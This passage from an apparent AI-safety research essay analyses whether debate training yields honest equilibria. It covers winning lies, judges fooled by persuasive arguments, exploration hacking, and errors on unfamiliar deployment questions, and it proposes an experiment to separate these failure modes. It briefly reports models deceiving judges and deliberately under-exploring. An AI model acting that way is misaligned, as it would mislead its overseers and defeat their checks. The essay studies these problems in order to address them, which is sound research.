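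A safety case could rest on the difficulty of finding winning lies, but it could not also use the usual equilibrium argument. If such lies exist, some equilibria are dishonest, so the claim that equilibria are honest is false. An exploration guarantee would further weaken the case, because it would show that the players had searched thoroughly enough to find the lies. The developer would instead have to show that this model, with this amount of training, could not find them. This argument from inability would no longer hold once the model became more capable or was trained for longer.

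Current evidence gives such an argument limited support. KataGo's self-play missed the ring attack for years, but a challenger trained to find weaknesses discovered it using a small fraction of KataGo's training compute. Language models have also found ways to fool judges early in training when no critic opposed them. Arcadia Alignment is concerned that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate.

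Demski also argues that a player in a stable honest regime would have to learn to lie from scratch in one training step to benefit from lying. This may be true of a player that learns only from the game, but it is less convincing for a language model, whose training data already includes a great deal of human deception and persuasion. Demski concluded that spelling out the argument "somewhat reduces my credulity in debate", because it would be difficult to gain confidence in its assumptions.

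### From training to deployment

A pair of policies could be at an honest equilibrium on the training questions and still do badly in use. For example, a proposer might be wrong on 1% of familiar questions and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the questions it gets in use are unfamiliar, its overall error rate would be about 3%, three times the rate in training. Most of the errors would be on the unfamiliar questions, where people may be least able to notice them.

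The continued training that Buhl and colleagues propose could correct this in a low-stakes deployment but not in a high-stakes one. Brown and colleagues saw similarly uneven learning in their experiment with health questions.

The wording of questions can also matter. A commenter on Demski's post imagines a system that learned to debate whether to adopt a policy. In use, people might ask only how much the policy would improve a certain measure. An accurate answer could omit a serious harm that a debate about adopting the policy would have exposed, unless training had rewarded critics for challenging the question itself.

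Progress on training might help here too. Buhl and colleagues hope to detect exploration hacking by finding contexts in which a model would behave differently, and the same method could generate training data that better resembles deployment. They also think that a theorem limiting the error rate should, in practice, give considerable confidence that the model is not badly misaligned. This is an informal judgement, and they list the link between honest answers and aligned actions as an open problem.

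### What each fix would leave unsolved

The training gap alone defeats the equilibrium argument as it stands, because no developer can support the claim that training has reached a global equilibrium. But the failures researchers have observed in debate training come mostly from judges that accept bad arguments and rules that reward critics for making them. Fixing any one of these problems would not be enough to save the argument.

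| Main concern | A single complete fix | Why the argument could still fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Proof that the players are at an approximate global equilibrium | The judge rewards some falsehoods, so the equilibrium includes wrong answers |
| Judge | A judge that rules correctly on every claim it hears | The critic never raises the flaw |
| Rules | A game whose equilibria are all honest if the judge is good | The judge is poor, or training settles away from equilibrium |
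| Whether equilibrium is necessary | Evidence that answers improve even with a dishonest critic | Improvement does not limit the error rate on questions without known answers |
| Whether training finds winning lies | Evidence that this training run found none | Further training or a stronger model may find them |
| Generalisation | Proof that behaviour in training carries over perfectly | The model carries its errors over as well |

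An experiment that varied training, the judge and the rules together could show which concern matters most in a given setting. Programming problems would be suitable because hidden tests can measure accuracy without influencing the reward. The experiment would compare two versions of each factor:

- **Training:** ordinary self-play, or self-play with regular training against new challengers.
- **Judge:** a weak model alone, or the same model with a program that runs any input the critic names and reports whether the output is correct.
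- **Rules:** a critic that always gains by attacking and speaks last, or one that pays for false claims that the proposer exposes, with simultaneous final statements.

These choices give eight combinations, each run with three random seeds, for a total of 24 training runs. The researchers would measure the accuracy of the proposer's first answers throughout training, on both familiar and withheld kinds of problem. They would also train new challengers against the final players to estimate how much each player could still gain.

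| Result | View it would support |
| --- | --- |
| Training against challengers reduces errors with either judge | Training is the main weakness |
| Training against challengers reduces errors only when the program helps the judge, and increases them otherwise | The judge is the main weakness |
| The new rules reduce errors with the same judge and training | The rules are the main weakness |
| Errors stay low although new challengers gain a lot of reward | Good answers do not require an equilibrium |
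| With the weak judge, errors fall and then rise as training continues | Honest play depended on not finding the winning lies |
| Errors fall on familiar problems but not on withheld ones | Generalisation is the main weakness |

A developer with a smaller budget could keep the rules fixed and vary only training and the judge. This would take 12 runs and would test the most important disagreement, which is whether bringing the players closer to equilibrium helps when the judge is unreliable.
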